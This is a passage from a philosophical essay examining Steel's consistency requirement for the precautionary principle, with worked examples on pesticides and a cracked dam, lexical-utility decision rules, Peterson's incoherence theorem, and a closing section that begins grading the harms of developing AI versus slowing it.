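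Steel also criticizes the restricted rule as arguably trivial. Critics agree that people should take a precaution that is nearly free and certain to prevent a possible catastrophe, but they say that real policy involves hard trade-offs. Cutting emissions, for example, costs a few per cent of world output and can't guarantee that no catastrophe happens. Gardiner's core rule, as Steel states it, therefore wouldn't recommend a carbon tax, while the catastrophe version would.

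### How much the reply proves

The climate example refutes premise 3, and critics can no longer dismiss every forceful version of the principle at once. But they could adopt a weaker premise, that a precaution *usually* triggers the version that recommends it. They would then conclude that the principle usually gives no guidance, and one counterexample can't refute that.

Steel has some evidence about how often precautions do serious harm. Boyer reports that his survey of environmental policy found many long and costly delays in dealing with real problems, while rushes into seriously harmful regulation were "relatively rare". This is only modest evidence against the weaker premise, because the consistency requirement concerns harms that were plausible when officials made the decision, and a plausible harm may never occur. The harms of regulation are also harder to see afterwards, because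 nobody can identify the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have saved.

According to Munthe, Steel claims that the consistency requirement eliminates versions of the precautionary principle that ban everything. Munthe thinks this is a mistake, because the requirement tests precautions, not versions of the principle. A version that bans everything would survive as a norm with no practical use, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. He proposes a separate condition, that a plausible version must not systematically ban all options. Munthe seems right, and as he says, the two conditions are compatible.

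When a precaution triggers the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it, the requirement rules out that justification. An official who relies on the any-deaths version no longer has to conclude that she must both close the reactors and keep them open, only that this version can't justify closing them. In practice that favours the status quo, so the reactors keep running unless she finds a milder measure or a better version that passes. She may not find one, especially if every option could end in catastrophe.

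## Can the wording be chosen so that a favoured measure always passes?

An official whose measure fails the consistency requirement can rewrite her version of the precautionary principle and run the test again, and the requirement doesn't limit how often she does this. The change may be small. A single word, "accident", was enough to let the closing of nuclear plants pass under the lost-region version. Munthe objects that there are "innumerable ways" to set the knowledge and harm conditions, and that these can lead to radically different measures that all satisfy Steel's requirement.

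The official can't always find a version that passes. If she could, the requirement would be nearly empty. But she does have a lot of freedom, mostly in the harm condition.

### What the requirement can eliminate

The test can rule out measures but never versions of the precautionary principle (PP), which is why Munthe rejects Steel's claim that consistency would "eliminate versions of PP that ban everything" (p. 38 of Steel's book). Steel treats Munthe's own condition, that a plausible version must not systematically ban every option, as a misunderstanding of consistency. Munthe replies that his condition was never about consistency.

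On one reading, Steel is nearly right. He builds versions of the precautionary principle for particular contexts, and a version that recommends against every option in some context is no use there. An official can drop it from that decision without asking whether it is still valid as a norm. But this doesn't help her much, because many of the remaining versions ban some options and not others, and they disagree about which. Munthe's condition has the same limit, since it also removes only versions that recommend against every option.

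Efficiency doesn't help her choose a version either, because she needs one before she can apply efficiency. Versions differ in what Munthe calls the "price of precaution", roughly how much people should give up for protection. One government could spend very little on precaution and another a great deal, and both could satisfy consistency and efficiency because they started from different conditions.

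Munthe thinks that only ethics can settle which conditions are right, and that Steel is avoiding ethics. Steel wants to avoid what he calls "controversial ethical theory baggage". Munthe seems right that choosing a harm condition requires an ethical judgement. It's less clear that it requires a whole ethical theory, since people can agree that losing a city is worse than losing a harvest while disagreeing about why.

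### What counts as a catastrophe

Steel grants that the precautionary principle remains "notoriously difficult to define". Manson thinks the parts of the tripod are also hard to define, above all the harm condition. He argues that even if climate change is clearly a catastrophe and the cost of a carbon tax clearly isn't, these two cases don't make the concept of catastrophe clear or help anyone compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

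Suppose a government considers closing most businesses for several months to slow an epidemic that might kill half a million people. The closures might cause a deep recession. If the government counts the deaths as a catastrophe and the recession as a mere cost, the closures pass under the catastrophe version. If it counts both as catastrophes, they fail. Both classifications are defensible, and both fit the meaning of "catastrophe".

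Manson raises the same problem about "irreversible". Steel uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, and Manson asks how long is too long. A fishery might need thirty years to recover from overfishing, but a town that depended on fishing might need just as long to recover if the government closes the fishery.

An official can make words like "catastrophe" precise by defining them with a number, such as at least a million deaths. That would prevent her from changing the meaning halfway through a decision. But she still has to choose the number, and she may know which numbers would let her measure pass.

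### How much freedom the choice leaves

If we simplify a little, we can work out exactly when a suitable version exists. The argument below doesn't come from Steel or his critics.

Rank every harm on two scales, one for the strength of the evidence and one for severity. A version sets a minimum on each scale, and it applies to an activity when one of the activity's harms reaches both minimums. The remedy is the same throughout, say a ban. A version *supports* a precaution if the target harm reaches both minimums and no countervailing harm does. Then:

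*Some version supports the precaution exactly when no countervailing harm is both at least as well evidenced and at least as severe as the target harm.*

The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose there is a countervailing harm that is at least as well evidenced and at least as severe as the target harm. Then, as with the invasion of Iraq, it reaches every minimum that the target harm reaches, so every version that applies to the target harm also recommends against the precaution. No version supports the precaution.
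2. Suppose there is no such countervailing harm. Set the two minimums exactly at the target harm's rankings. The target harm reaches both. Every countervailing harm is either less well evidenced or less severe than the target harm, so it misses at least one minimum. This version supports the precaution.

Step 2 shows that having such a countervailing harm is the only way for a measure to fail under every version of this kind.

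The result also makes it much easier to check a claim that no version could justify some measure, such as an invasion or a pause in AI development. A critic has to examine only one of the innumerable versions, the one with its minimums set exactly at the target harm, because a measure that fails under that version fails under all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a government considers banning a pesticide that might wipe out the insects that pollinate crops. Losing them would be disastrous, but the evidence that the pesticide would do this is little more than a plausible mechanism. The ban would reduce harvests for a few years, which is a less severe harm, but there is strong evidence for it.

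Put both scales from 1 to 5. For evidence, 1 is speculation, 2 is a plausible mechanism, 3 is some direct evidence, 4 is strong evidence and 5 is proof. The rankings, which are made up, are:

- loss of the pollinators (target harm): evidence 2, severity 5;
- smaller harvests (countervailing harm): evidence 4, severity 3.

The evidence for smaller harvests is stronger than for the loss of the pollinators, but the harm is less severe, so some version supports the ban. One such version, written (2, 5), requires a harm to score at least 2 for evidence and 5 for severity. The loss of the pollinators meets both minimums, but smaller harvests are not severe enough.

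An opponent of the ban can choose minimums of (4, 3). Smaller harvests meet both, so her version recommends against the ban. The evidence for the loss of the pollinators falls below its minimum, so her version does not recommend against leaving the pesticide on sale. Her position is as consistent as the defender's.

There are 25 possible pairs of minimums, and each does one of four things:

| Minimum for evidence | Minimum for severity 1 to 3 | Minimum for severity 4 or 5 |
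|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Recommends the ban and also recommends against it | Recommends the ban only |
| 3 or 4 | Recommends against the ban only | Doesn't apply to either |
| 5 | Doesn't apply to either | Doesn't apply to either |

Four versions support the ban, six oppose it, six recommend both for and against it, and nine don't apply. The counts mean little, because they would change if the scales had more steps. But an official who is free to choose any version can reach whichever verdict she prefers and still meet the consistency requirement.

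She loses that freedom when the ban's harm ranks at least as high as the pesticide's on both scales. If there were strong evidence that the ban would reduce harvests, and the reduction were large enough to cause a famine as bad as the loss of the pollinators, the countervailing harm would be (4, 5). Every version that applied to the pesticide would then apply to the ban, whatever minimums she chose.

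### More freedom than the result allows

The result assumes that a harm condition sets a minimum level of severity. Steel's harm conditions don't always do this, since "irreversible" picks out a kind of harm, and an irreversible harm can be small. An official who can specify kinds of harm has much more room to choose wording that lets her favoured measure pass.

The nuclear closures are an example. If small contributions to climate change count, the closures add to a harm that is probably as severe as a meltdown and certainly better supported by evidence. The result above then implies that no version based only on evidence and severity could support closing the plants early. The lost-region version supported it because the word "accident" excluded climate change as a different kind of harm.

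There can be good reasons to treat one kind of harm separately from others. For example, many people think it's worse to poison someone than to let a disease kill them. But if an official may single out any kind of harm, she can choose one that includes the harm she wants to prevent and excludes her measure's side effects, and nearly every measure will pass. So she should have a reason for the distinction that she would still accept if it counted against her measure. The consistency requirement has a gap because it doesn't demand such a reason.

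Harms that can't be compared have a similar effect. The proof still works if some harms can't be ranked by severity, because it depends only on whether a countervailing harm is *at least as severe* as the target harm. Suppose a health catastrophe is neither more severe than an economic one, nor less severe, nor equally severe. Then a version can set its minimum at the health catastrophe, and the economic one doesn't reach it. A version that sets its minimum at the economic catastrophe supports the other side. Manson's worry about comparing catastrophes is therefore more than a complaint about vagueness, because both sides can pass whenever two harms can't be compared.

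Most measures also have more than one target harm, and a defender needs only one that no countervailing harm outranks. If the pesticide also makes farm workers ill, she can justify the ban by that harm instead. This seems less objectionable than choosing convenient kinds of harm, since the danger she cites is real and she accepts the same minimums for her measure.

### Accepting two versions at once

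So far each side has used one version, but both are quite reasonable, and many people would accept both. The defender's version, (2, 5), calls for action on thin evidence when the harm would be disastrous. Her opponent's, (4, 3), calls for action against a lesser harm when the evidence is strong. Boyer even likes that Steel's account comes in degrees, so that a medium harm can call for a small precaution and a greater harm for a greater one.

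Someone who accepts both versions gets contradictory advice about the pesticide, since the (2, 5) version recommends banning it and the (4, 3) version recommends against a ban. Neither recommendation breaks the consistency requirement, which a measure fails only when the version that recommends it also recommends against it.

The philosopher Sune Holm worries that incoherence may return within Steel's framework, and this is one way it could happen. Holm is largely sympathetic to Steel. He is answering Bedau and Triant, who argue that regulators of synthetic biology are "in the dark" about the consequences of their choices, and that they shouldn't appeal to the precautionary principle because it leaves out too much of what deciding virtuously involves. Holm finds it unclear what a virtue-based approach would mean for a regulator. He thinks the charge of incoherence is central to their criticism,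 and that Steel's tripod is a strong response to it, though perhaps not a complete one.

Steel could make the requirement stricter, so that a measure has to pass under every version the official accepts. That would remove the contradiction, but in the pesticide case it would leave her with no justified precaution in either direction. (4, 3) would block the ban, and (2, 5) would block justifying continued sale of the pesticide as a precaution against smaller harvests. The more versions she accepted, the more often this would happen, and with enough of them she would face something like the paralysis that Steel set out to avoid.

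She could also rank her versions, for example by giving priority to the one with the higher severity minimum. That would avoid both problems, but the rule isn't part of the tripod or of proportionality, and it would commit her to ignoring any number of well-evidenced lesser harms whenever a disaster was plausible.

Some people think a rational decision-maker can't ignore lesser harms in this way. Peterson's proof that the principle is incoherent relies on an "Archimedean" condition, roughly that a large enough change in one outcome's probability can always make up for a change in another's. Fixed minimums violate that condition. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* criticises the condition and argues that Peterson's proof fails because some of its premises should be rejected. Rejecting the condition makes minimums permissible, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to set them.

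### What limits the choice

The most obvious limit is that the minimums apply to the measure as well as the threat. If an official bans the pesticide because of a plausible mechanism by which it could cause a disaster, her measure fails when someone describes an equally plausible mechanism by which the ban could lead to one as bad. This seriously constrains people who want to act on speculation, because it's usually easy to speculate about the measure too.

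The consistency requirement works only if the same standards are used to rank the evidence. Steel argues that scientists may let concern for health and the environment influence how much evidence they require. Manson objects that this could count the same harm two or three times. In his example, scientists with precautionary values study genetically modified crops and are more likely to report a danger. Their government has told regulators to use some version of the precautionary principle, and the regulators apply one they designed specially for such crops. Manson doubts that this is fair.

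His objection matters here because a small difference in ranking can change the verdict. Suppose the pesticide and the ban could each lead to an equally severe disaster, and the evidence for each ranks at 2. No version supports the ban. But if cautious scientists raise the evidence about the pesticide to 3 and not the evidence about the ban, (3, 5) supports the ban. The knowledge condition is the same for both harms, but the scientists have already introduced a bias in ranking the evidence. To prevent this, they would have to be equally cautious about evidence of the ban's dangers.

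The Meta-Precautionary Principle also limits the choice of wording, because it can rule out versions of the precautionary principle, while consistency only rules out measures. Munthe describes it as a sort of adequacy condition for versions. It clearly excludes any version that sets the minimum for evidence at 5, since that means waiting for proof.

It is harder to say whether the principle excludes (4, 3). A defender of the ban could argue that losing the pollinators is a serious threat, and that the opponent's version leaves it out only because the evidence is weak. If so, the principle excludes every evidence minimum above 2, and every remaining version either supports the ban or recommends both for and against it. On that strict reading, a more severe harm backed by a plausible mechanism would always have the advantage over a milder harm, however certain the milder one was.

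The opponent can reply that she is refusing to act because there is strong evidence that the ban would do serious harm, not because of uncertainty. She can also point out that the principle excludes rules that let uncertainty block action, and that asking for some direct evidence is unlikely to block all action. Her reading seems better, because the strict reading would in effect fix the knowledge condition at a plausible mechanism for all serious threats, and Steel refuses to adopt any fixed standard of evidence. But on her reading the principle removes only the most extreme versions.

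### Steel's uniqueness theorem

An Appendix to Steel's book formalises the tripod and, according to Boyer, includes "an important uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of PP". This theorem need not conflict with the pesticide example, where consistency alone leaves four versions that support the ban. A uniqueness theorem shows that only one version meets certain conditions, and here those conditions have to include more than consistency.

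According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel advises officials to set the harm condition by a safety target and then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that passes. This advice would supply the extra conditions. If the theorem formalises this advice, it fits the derivation well.

To see how, add one more countervailing harm to the example. Someone speculates that the ban could set off a chain of events ending in a disaster as bad as the loss of the pollinators, which is (1, 5). Now suppose the official sets her severity minimum at 5. With an evidence minimum of 1, the speculation counts and the ban fails. With a minimum of 2, the speculation drops out and the ban passes. So 2 is the least demanding minimum that works, and (2, 5) is the only version that fits the advice. (This depends on the evidence scale having separate steps. On a continuous scale, any minimum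 above 1 would exclude the speculation, and there is no smallest number above 1.)

But another official might choose a stricter safety target and set her severity minimum at 3, so that smaller harvests count as missing the target. With an evidence minimum of 1 or 2, her version recommends against both the ban and the pesticide. With an evidence minimum of 3, it recommends against only the ban. If she follows the same advice, she ends up with (3, 3) and keeps the pesticide on sale.

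So the advice can pick out a unique version for each safety target, but two officials with different targets can still reach opposite verdicts. Slightly surprisingly, the official who is stricter about harm leaves the pesticide on the market, because with a low severity minimum the ban's milder side effects also count, and the evidence for those is better.

Boyer calls the theorem important but concludes that people cannot apply Steel's proposal as a rule without discussion and value judgements. That seems right about the safety target in particular.

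### Reasons for choosing one version over another

Steel's historical survey of environmental policy found that delaying regulation did harm more often than rushing into it. This supports some versions over others, though the survey covers less than he needs. Boyer points out that its evidence concerns catastrophes, a knowledge condition at the level of a plausible mechanism, health and the environment, and public policy. Within those limits, the official has a reason to prefer something like (2, 5) to (4, 3) that doesn't depend on which measure she favours, but the survey gives her much less reason to do so elsewhere.

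Munthe doubts that history can do even this much. Steel treats the delays as errors that call for correction, but Munthe argues that this takes an ethical judgement, which Steel doesn't defend. Someone who cared much more about the costs of regulation might see the same delays as reasonable caution about spending money. The objection is correct, but it has less force in the worst cases, because few people would need an ethical theory to judge that a delay that led to thousands of avoidable deaths was an error.

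Another approach treats the choice as political. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, try to justify the principle in that way. On such a view, a legislature could set the safety target and leave officials only to rank the evidence and apply the chosen version. Legislators would need to set the target before anyone proposed a particular measure, because otherwise they could tailor it to the measure as easily as an official could. Even then, they would often know roughly which industries a target would affect.

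The European Commission's guideline that measures should be comparable to those already taken in similar cases would also help. An official who used (2, 5) against one pesticide would have to use it for the next, even if banning that one was inconvenient for her. Steel lets the conditions vary with context, so the official could claim the new case was different, but she would have to explain how.

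## What follows when every option could end in catastrophe?

Suppose a dam above a large city has cracked. If the reservoir stays full, the dam may burst and kill hundreds of thousands of people. Engineers could drain the reservoir, but the water helps hold up the sides of the valley, and a landslide into the half-empty lake could send a wave over the dam. A similar disaster killed about 2,000 people at the Vajont dam in Italy in 1963, while engineers were lowering the lake. Millions of people live below the cracked dam, too many to evacuate for the months that repairs would take.

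Keeping the reservoir full and draining it both meet the conditions of the catastrophe version, because each could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. So that version can't justify draining the reservoir as a precaution against a burst dam, or keeping it full as a precaution against a landslide. Every measure fails Steel's consistency requirement, and the official in charge gets no advice. People who think that racing ahead with AI and pausing it could both be disastrous face the same kind of choice.

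### Is no advice better than contradictory advice?

The requirement does improve the decision-maker's position a little. She no longer has a principle that rules out every option, and she can decide on other grounds, such as how likely each disaster is. Similarly, a doctor is better off with a guideline that doesn't cover her patient than with one that requires her both to operate and not to operate, because she at least knows to look elsewhere.

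But Sunstein complained that the principle gives no guidance, and that is still true here. An official with a week to decide needs some way of choosing, and the principle gives her none when the stakes are highest. As with the reactors, the lack of advice also favours the status quo, which here is a full reservoir. If she would drain it if the science were settled, but leaves it full because the science isn't, she is using uncertainty as a reason for inaction, which Steel's Meta-Precautionary Principle rules out.

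*Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?* explains that, on Steel's account, an official whose precaution fails the consistency requirement has to adjust the tripod. She could raise the knowledge condition step by step until one of the dangers no longer counts. Suppose there is strong evidence that a crack like this can burst a dam, but only a plausible mechanism for the landslide. If she demands some direct evidence, the landslide is excluded and draining passes the consistency requirement.

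Strong evidence for a danger doesn't make the danger likely. The engineers might understand the crack well enough to put the chance of a burst at one in a thousand. Nobody may have studied the sides of the valley, where the chance of a landslide could be one in twenty. Raising the knowledge condition would then favour draining because people know less about its dangers. To avoid this, she has to compare the probabilities of the disasters, which the consistency requirement doesn't require.

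### Lexical utilities

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule in 2021 that makes this comparison, and Steel and Bartha extended it in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). The rule uses *lexical utilities* to rank options first by their probability of catastrophe. Ordinary costs and benefits matter only when two options have the same probability of catastrophe.

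Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states the rule with two utility functions. The first, u₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Let s₁ to sₙ be the possible states of the world, and p(sᵢ | A) the probability of state sᵢ if the official chooses option A. Each option then has two expected utilities:

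EU₁(A) = Σ u₁(A, sᵢ) × p(sᵢ | A)

EU₂(A) = Σ u₂(A, sᵢ) × p(sᵢ | A)

Since u₁ is always 0 or −1, EU₁(A) is simply minus the probability that A leads to a catastrophe. The official should choose B over A if either of these holds:

- EU₁(B) is greater than EU₁(A), so B is less likely to end in catastrophe;
- EU₁(B) equals EU₁(A), and EU₂(B) is greater than EU₂(A).

Here are some made-up numbers for the dam:

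| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 3% | None |
| Drain it in a week | 2% | $1 billion |
| Drain it over three months | 1% | $2 billion |
| Drain it over three months through a new tunnel | 1% | $5 billion |

The last two options tie for the lowest probability of catastrophe, so the official compares their costs and drains the reservoir over three months without the tunnel.

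That option still fails Steel's requirement under the catastrophe version, because it could plausibly end in a catastrophe. So the lexical rule can recommend a measure that the requirement rules out, provided every alternative is at least as dangerous. The rule and the requirement agree when the activity carries a chance of catastrophe and the precaution carries none, as Steel thinks is true of a carbon tax.

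The rule extends to several catastrophes at once. If all of them are equally bad, Steel and Bartha's model minimises the expected number of catastrophes. But for "terminal" catastrophes, such as extinction, after which nothing that happens makes any difference, it minimises the probability that one occurs. Suppose one plan has a 10 per cent chance of a single catastrophe, and another has a 6 per cent chance of two together. The expected numbers are 0.10 and 0.12, so the model ranks the first plan higher. If the catastrophes are terminal, it ranks the second higher, because a second catastrophe would make the outcome no worse.

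An official also has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. Health authorities have used the precautionary principle to bar men who have sex with men from giving blood, because HIV is more common among them. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) ask whether this amounts to justifying discrimination, and they generalise the lexical model to include ethical catastrophes.

### The price of putting catastrophe first

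Bartha and DesRoches regard their model as both largely faithful to Steel's account and a correction of it. The model satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under risk, except *continuity*. Continuity implies that for any outcome, however bad, some gambles that might lead to it are acceptable.

Giving up continuity has odd results. Suppose an engineer offers to line the whole valley with concrete while the reservoir drains, which would bring the total cost to $200 billion and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Under the lexical rule, the official has to accept. Someone maximising expected utility would accept only if the catastrophe were at least as bad as losing nearly $2,000 trillion, many times the world's yearly output.

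Steel and Bartha try to answer a related criticism, that the principle is irrational because it can't explain how to divide money between several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and ordinary problems. They argue that the lexical model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other goals. That can happen once more spending on prevention stops reducing the chance of disaster. But as long as the concrete lowers the chance of catastrophe even slightly, and the money couldn't reduce that chance more elsewhere, she can't spend it on schools under the simple rule.

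Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit to people's welfare could ever outweigh even a tiny chance of a public health catastrophe. The model's defenders mostly don't make that claim. Bartha and DesRoches argue that the probabilities and utilities in a high-stakes decision are often too indeterminate for the standard calculation, and that the need to act can then justify treating catastrophe as if it had absolute priority. Steel and Bartha similarly argue that the model can be a good enough approximation and lead to better decisions than one that needs precise probabilities. This seems a reasonable defence when one option is much more dangerous than another. It is weaker when the options are about equally dangerous, because the choice then depends on the approximation.

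### Comparing the probabilities

The catastrophe version requires only a plausible mechanism for each disaster, while the lexical rule requires a comparison of how likely each option is to end in one. The official doesn't always need numbers to make that comparison, because Bartha and DesRoches offer a qualitative form of the rule. If the engineers agree that slow draining is the least dangerous option, she can act on that.

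But she has to rank the options by their total probability of catastrophe, and ranking the individual catastrophes by probability may not be enough to do that. Suppose that fast draining could cause a landslide, and slow draining could cause a smaller landslide or a burst dam while the water is still high. The engineers agree that the landslide from fast draining is the most likely of the three events, but this doesn't settle which option is safer. If that landslide has a probability of 3 per cent and the other two events 1 per cent each, slow draining is safer. If the other two are 2 per cent each and can't both happen, fast draining is safer.

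Sometimes nobody can rank the options, and then the lexical rule provides no more guidance than the consistency requirement. Treating the probabilities as equal and letting ordinary costs decide would be a mistake, because not knowing which of two numbers is larger is different from knowing that they are the same. Since doing nothing is usually cheap, the mistake would also favour doing nothing. The rule therefore helps with some hard cases, probably including the dam case, since engineers have experience of cracks and landslides. It helps much less with dangers that have no precedent.

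### Stefánsson's trilemma

Even with perfect probabilities, the rule needs a line between catastrophes and other outcomes. Stefánsson argues that this line causes problems wherever and however it is drawn.

His example is a government deciding whether to lock down early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The economic advisers agree on how many billions it would gain by staying open. The health experts agree that staying open would put at most x − 1 extra patients in intensive care, and the government counts x as a catastrophe. It is about to stay open when a fringe expert says he thinks the number will be x. He is known for being controversial for the sake of it, and everyone trusts him least, but there is some chance that he's right. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

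The whole difference comes from one extra patient, which seems absurd. A defender might say that x is special because hospitals can treat only x − 1 patients. Stefánsson replies that even then only one person goes without the care they need, which is tragic but can't justify treating the two outcomes so differently.

The natural response is to make the line vague, so that no single patient ever turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But there could then be a long series of policies in which each puts one more patient in intensive care than the one before and brings in enough extra money to make up for it. The government should prefer each policy to the one before. If the series starts at 1,000 patients, which is clearly not a catastrophe, and ends at 50,000, which clearly is, the government should also prefer the first policy to the last, however much money is involved, so its preferences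 are circular. It could avoid this by holding that somewhere in the middle, where the line is unclear, it may not choose either of two neighbouring policies, but that brings back the paralysis the model was supposed to avoid.

So the rule gives extreme weight to the smallest difference, permits cycles, or leads to paralysis. Stefánsson accepts that it may still work better in practice than the alternatives, because real forecasts aren't exact to one patient and ministers don't face endless series of policies. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, in which case the line between them isn't arbitrary. Steel's consistency requirement already has a form of the same problem, because one extra victim can make a side effect meet the harm condition, so that a precaution that would have passed fails. A defender should probably accept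 a sharp line and treat it as a rule of thumb, like a speed limit. That's easier for someone who defends the model as an approximation than for someone who thinks it describes what matters.

A second form of the trilemma is harder to dismiss, because it concerns small probabilities instead of small harms. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but he doubts that anyone could justifiably have been 100 per cent certain of this. If any chance of extinction counts, no benefit could have justified the experiment. If officials ignore chances below some threshold, one more dissenting professor might push their estimate above it.

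Stefánsson argues that even if every option carries some chance of extinction, not just the collider, the rule would pick whichever had the lowest chance, and a tiny difference would still override everything else. This matters in the hard case, where every option is dangerous and the differences may be too small to estimate reliably.

### Weighing costs first

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a rule that reverses the order. The official first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. She then chooses the one that does best on its least favourable estimate.

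Suppose a catastrophe at the dam would be as bad as losing $500 billion, and the engineers disagree about the crack. If it is minor, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent with a full reservoir, 0.5 per cent with slow draining and 0.49 per cent with slow draining and concrete. If it is serious, the chances are 3, 1 and 0.99 per cent. Adding the ordinary costs gives these expected losses:

| Option | If the crack is minor | If the crack is serious |
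|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Drain it over three months | $4.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Drain it and line the valley | $202 billion | $205 billion |

Lining the valley isn't the best option on either estimate, so she drops it. Of the other two, draining has the smaller worst figure, $7 billion against $15 billion, so she drains the reservoir. With this rule she guards against the crack without spending heavily on concrete. But the rule requires a figure, or range of figures, for how bad a catastrophe would be, which the lexical rule doesn't. Stewart expects strong supporters of precaution to prefer Bartha's order.

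### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson's charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent is a different matter from anything that happens at the dam. In his more powerful theorem, from 2006, he claims that four conditions on a decision-maker's preferences contradict each other:

- *Precaution.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, she prefers the other act, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
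- *The Archimedean condition.* If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better non-fatal one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another in every state of the world, she doesn't prefer the other.
- *Total order.* She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.

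Peterson concludes that Precaution is the one to give up, because the others look reasonable.

Steel's reply, on pages 41 and 42 of his book, challenges the Archimedean condition. He imagines someone who can sort outcomes only into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence only into a few grades such as "strong" and "minimal". He asks what increase in the credibility of a catastrophe would *precisely* offset a better chance of an excellent outcome. Any answer would be arbitrary, because she has no measure of how much better excellent is than good. So it's unreasonable to demand that someone with only qualitative information satisfy the condition.

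Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the balance needn't be precise. It is enough if some increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be *at least* made up for, which someone can be sure of without numbers. From this weaker condition he proves a stronger theorem that doesn't need Dominance. Suppose, for example, that one percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", and that plans A, B and C have a 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a big enough ordinary gain makes up for half a point, B can be at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B. By transitivity, C is then at least as good as A. But C is a full point riskier than A, so Precaution favours A over C.

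Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition for another reason. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* he argues that the principle treats fatal outcomes as different in kind, so that no ordinary benefit can compensate for them, while the condition assumes that some benefit can, so anyone who accepts the principle must reject the condition.

He also thinks that Peterson's version of Precaution misrepresents the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team has to fix a leak at a nuclear plant. Suppose one method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the team in a single way, and the other could kill them in five separate ways, each with a 4 per cent chance. The second method is about twice as dangerous, but Peterson's condition favours it because 4 per cent is less than 10. Stefánsson replies that the condition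 still holds when each act has only one possible fatal outcome, and that this is enough for the contradiction. That seems right, so the argument depends on whether to accept trade-offs.

Stewart's generalisation replaces the Archimedean condition with the assumption that, in at least one pair of options, the riskier is acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This directly contradicts his version of Precaution, and he doesn't need to assume that people can compare every pair of options. The assumption is so weak that it is hard to deny. But it is also very nearly the denial of Precaution, so a committed supporter of the principle will not be surprised at having to reject it.

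In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, a later reply to Peterson, Boyer-Kassem (2017) concludes that the theorem shows where the principle departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that a supporter who breaks the Archimedean condition is inconsistent only with something she never accepted. Steel has told Stefánsson that he similarly reads the later theorems as identifying the conditions he has to reject. The lexical rule, for example, breaks the Archimedean condition but keeps transitivity.

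Rejecting the condition still creates a problem for Steel, who doesn't want the principle to be absolutist. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research for its benefits, such as fewer traffic deaths, even when they know some scholars warn of catastrophe. Someone who thinks this support could be reasonable, even though the research makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely, accepts a trade-off that Precaution forbids.

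The consistency requirement supports neither side of this dispute, because Peterson's contradiction doesn't depend on side effects. Plans A, B and C could be three precautions that do no harm themselves but leave a 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent chance, respectively, of the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. All three would pass the requirement, and the chain from A to B to C would still produce the contradiction. Draining the reservoir would still fail the requirement if we gave up the Archimedean condition, because a landslide would still be a plausible catastrophe.

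## Which harms of developing AI and of slowing it have to be counted?

An official applying Steel's requirement to a measure that slows AI needs two lists, one of the harms of developing AI without the measure and one of the harms the measure might cause or allow. Steel doesn't discuss AI in his book, so the lists and grades below are an application of his test, and he might grade some entries differently.

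### How to grade a harm

Three levels of severity are enough here. A harm is *serious* if it is bad enough for a government to act on but kills fewer than a million people. *Mass death* means a million deaths or more. A *permanent catastrophe* is human extinction or people permanently losing control over their future.

The evidence also comes in three grades. A harm is *observed* if AI, or slowing AI, has already caused it. It has a *precedent* if something similar has caused it. It is *mechanism only* if each step toward it is plausible but nobody has seen anything close to it. The precedent grade resembles a sample knowledge condition in Manson's review of Steel's book: "precedents indicate the technology causes the effect".

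Evidence for a small harm doesn't support a large one equally well, so each harm needs a separate grade at each level of severity. A harm that depends on several steps gets the grade of its least supported step. For example, pandemics have killed millions of people, but nobody has yet seen AI help someone start one, so an AI-assisted pandemic is graded "mechanism only." An official who ignored these rules could easily grade one list of harms more strictly than the other.

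### The dangers of going ahead

Most of the dangers get worse if AI speeds up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a speed-up that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, worked on the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some people inside the industry share the concern.

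According to Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research and development that AI systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Whether such automation leads to an explosion in AI progress depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to overcome this difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1.

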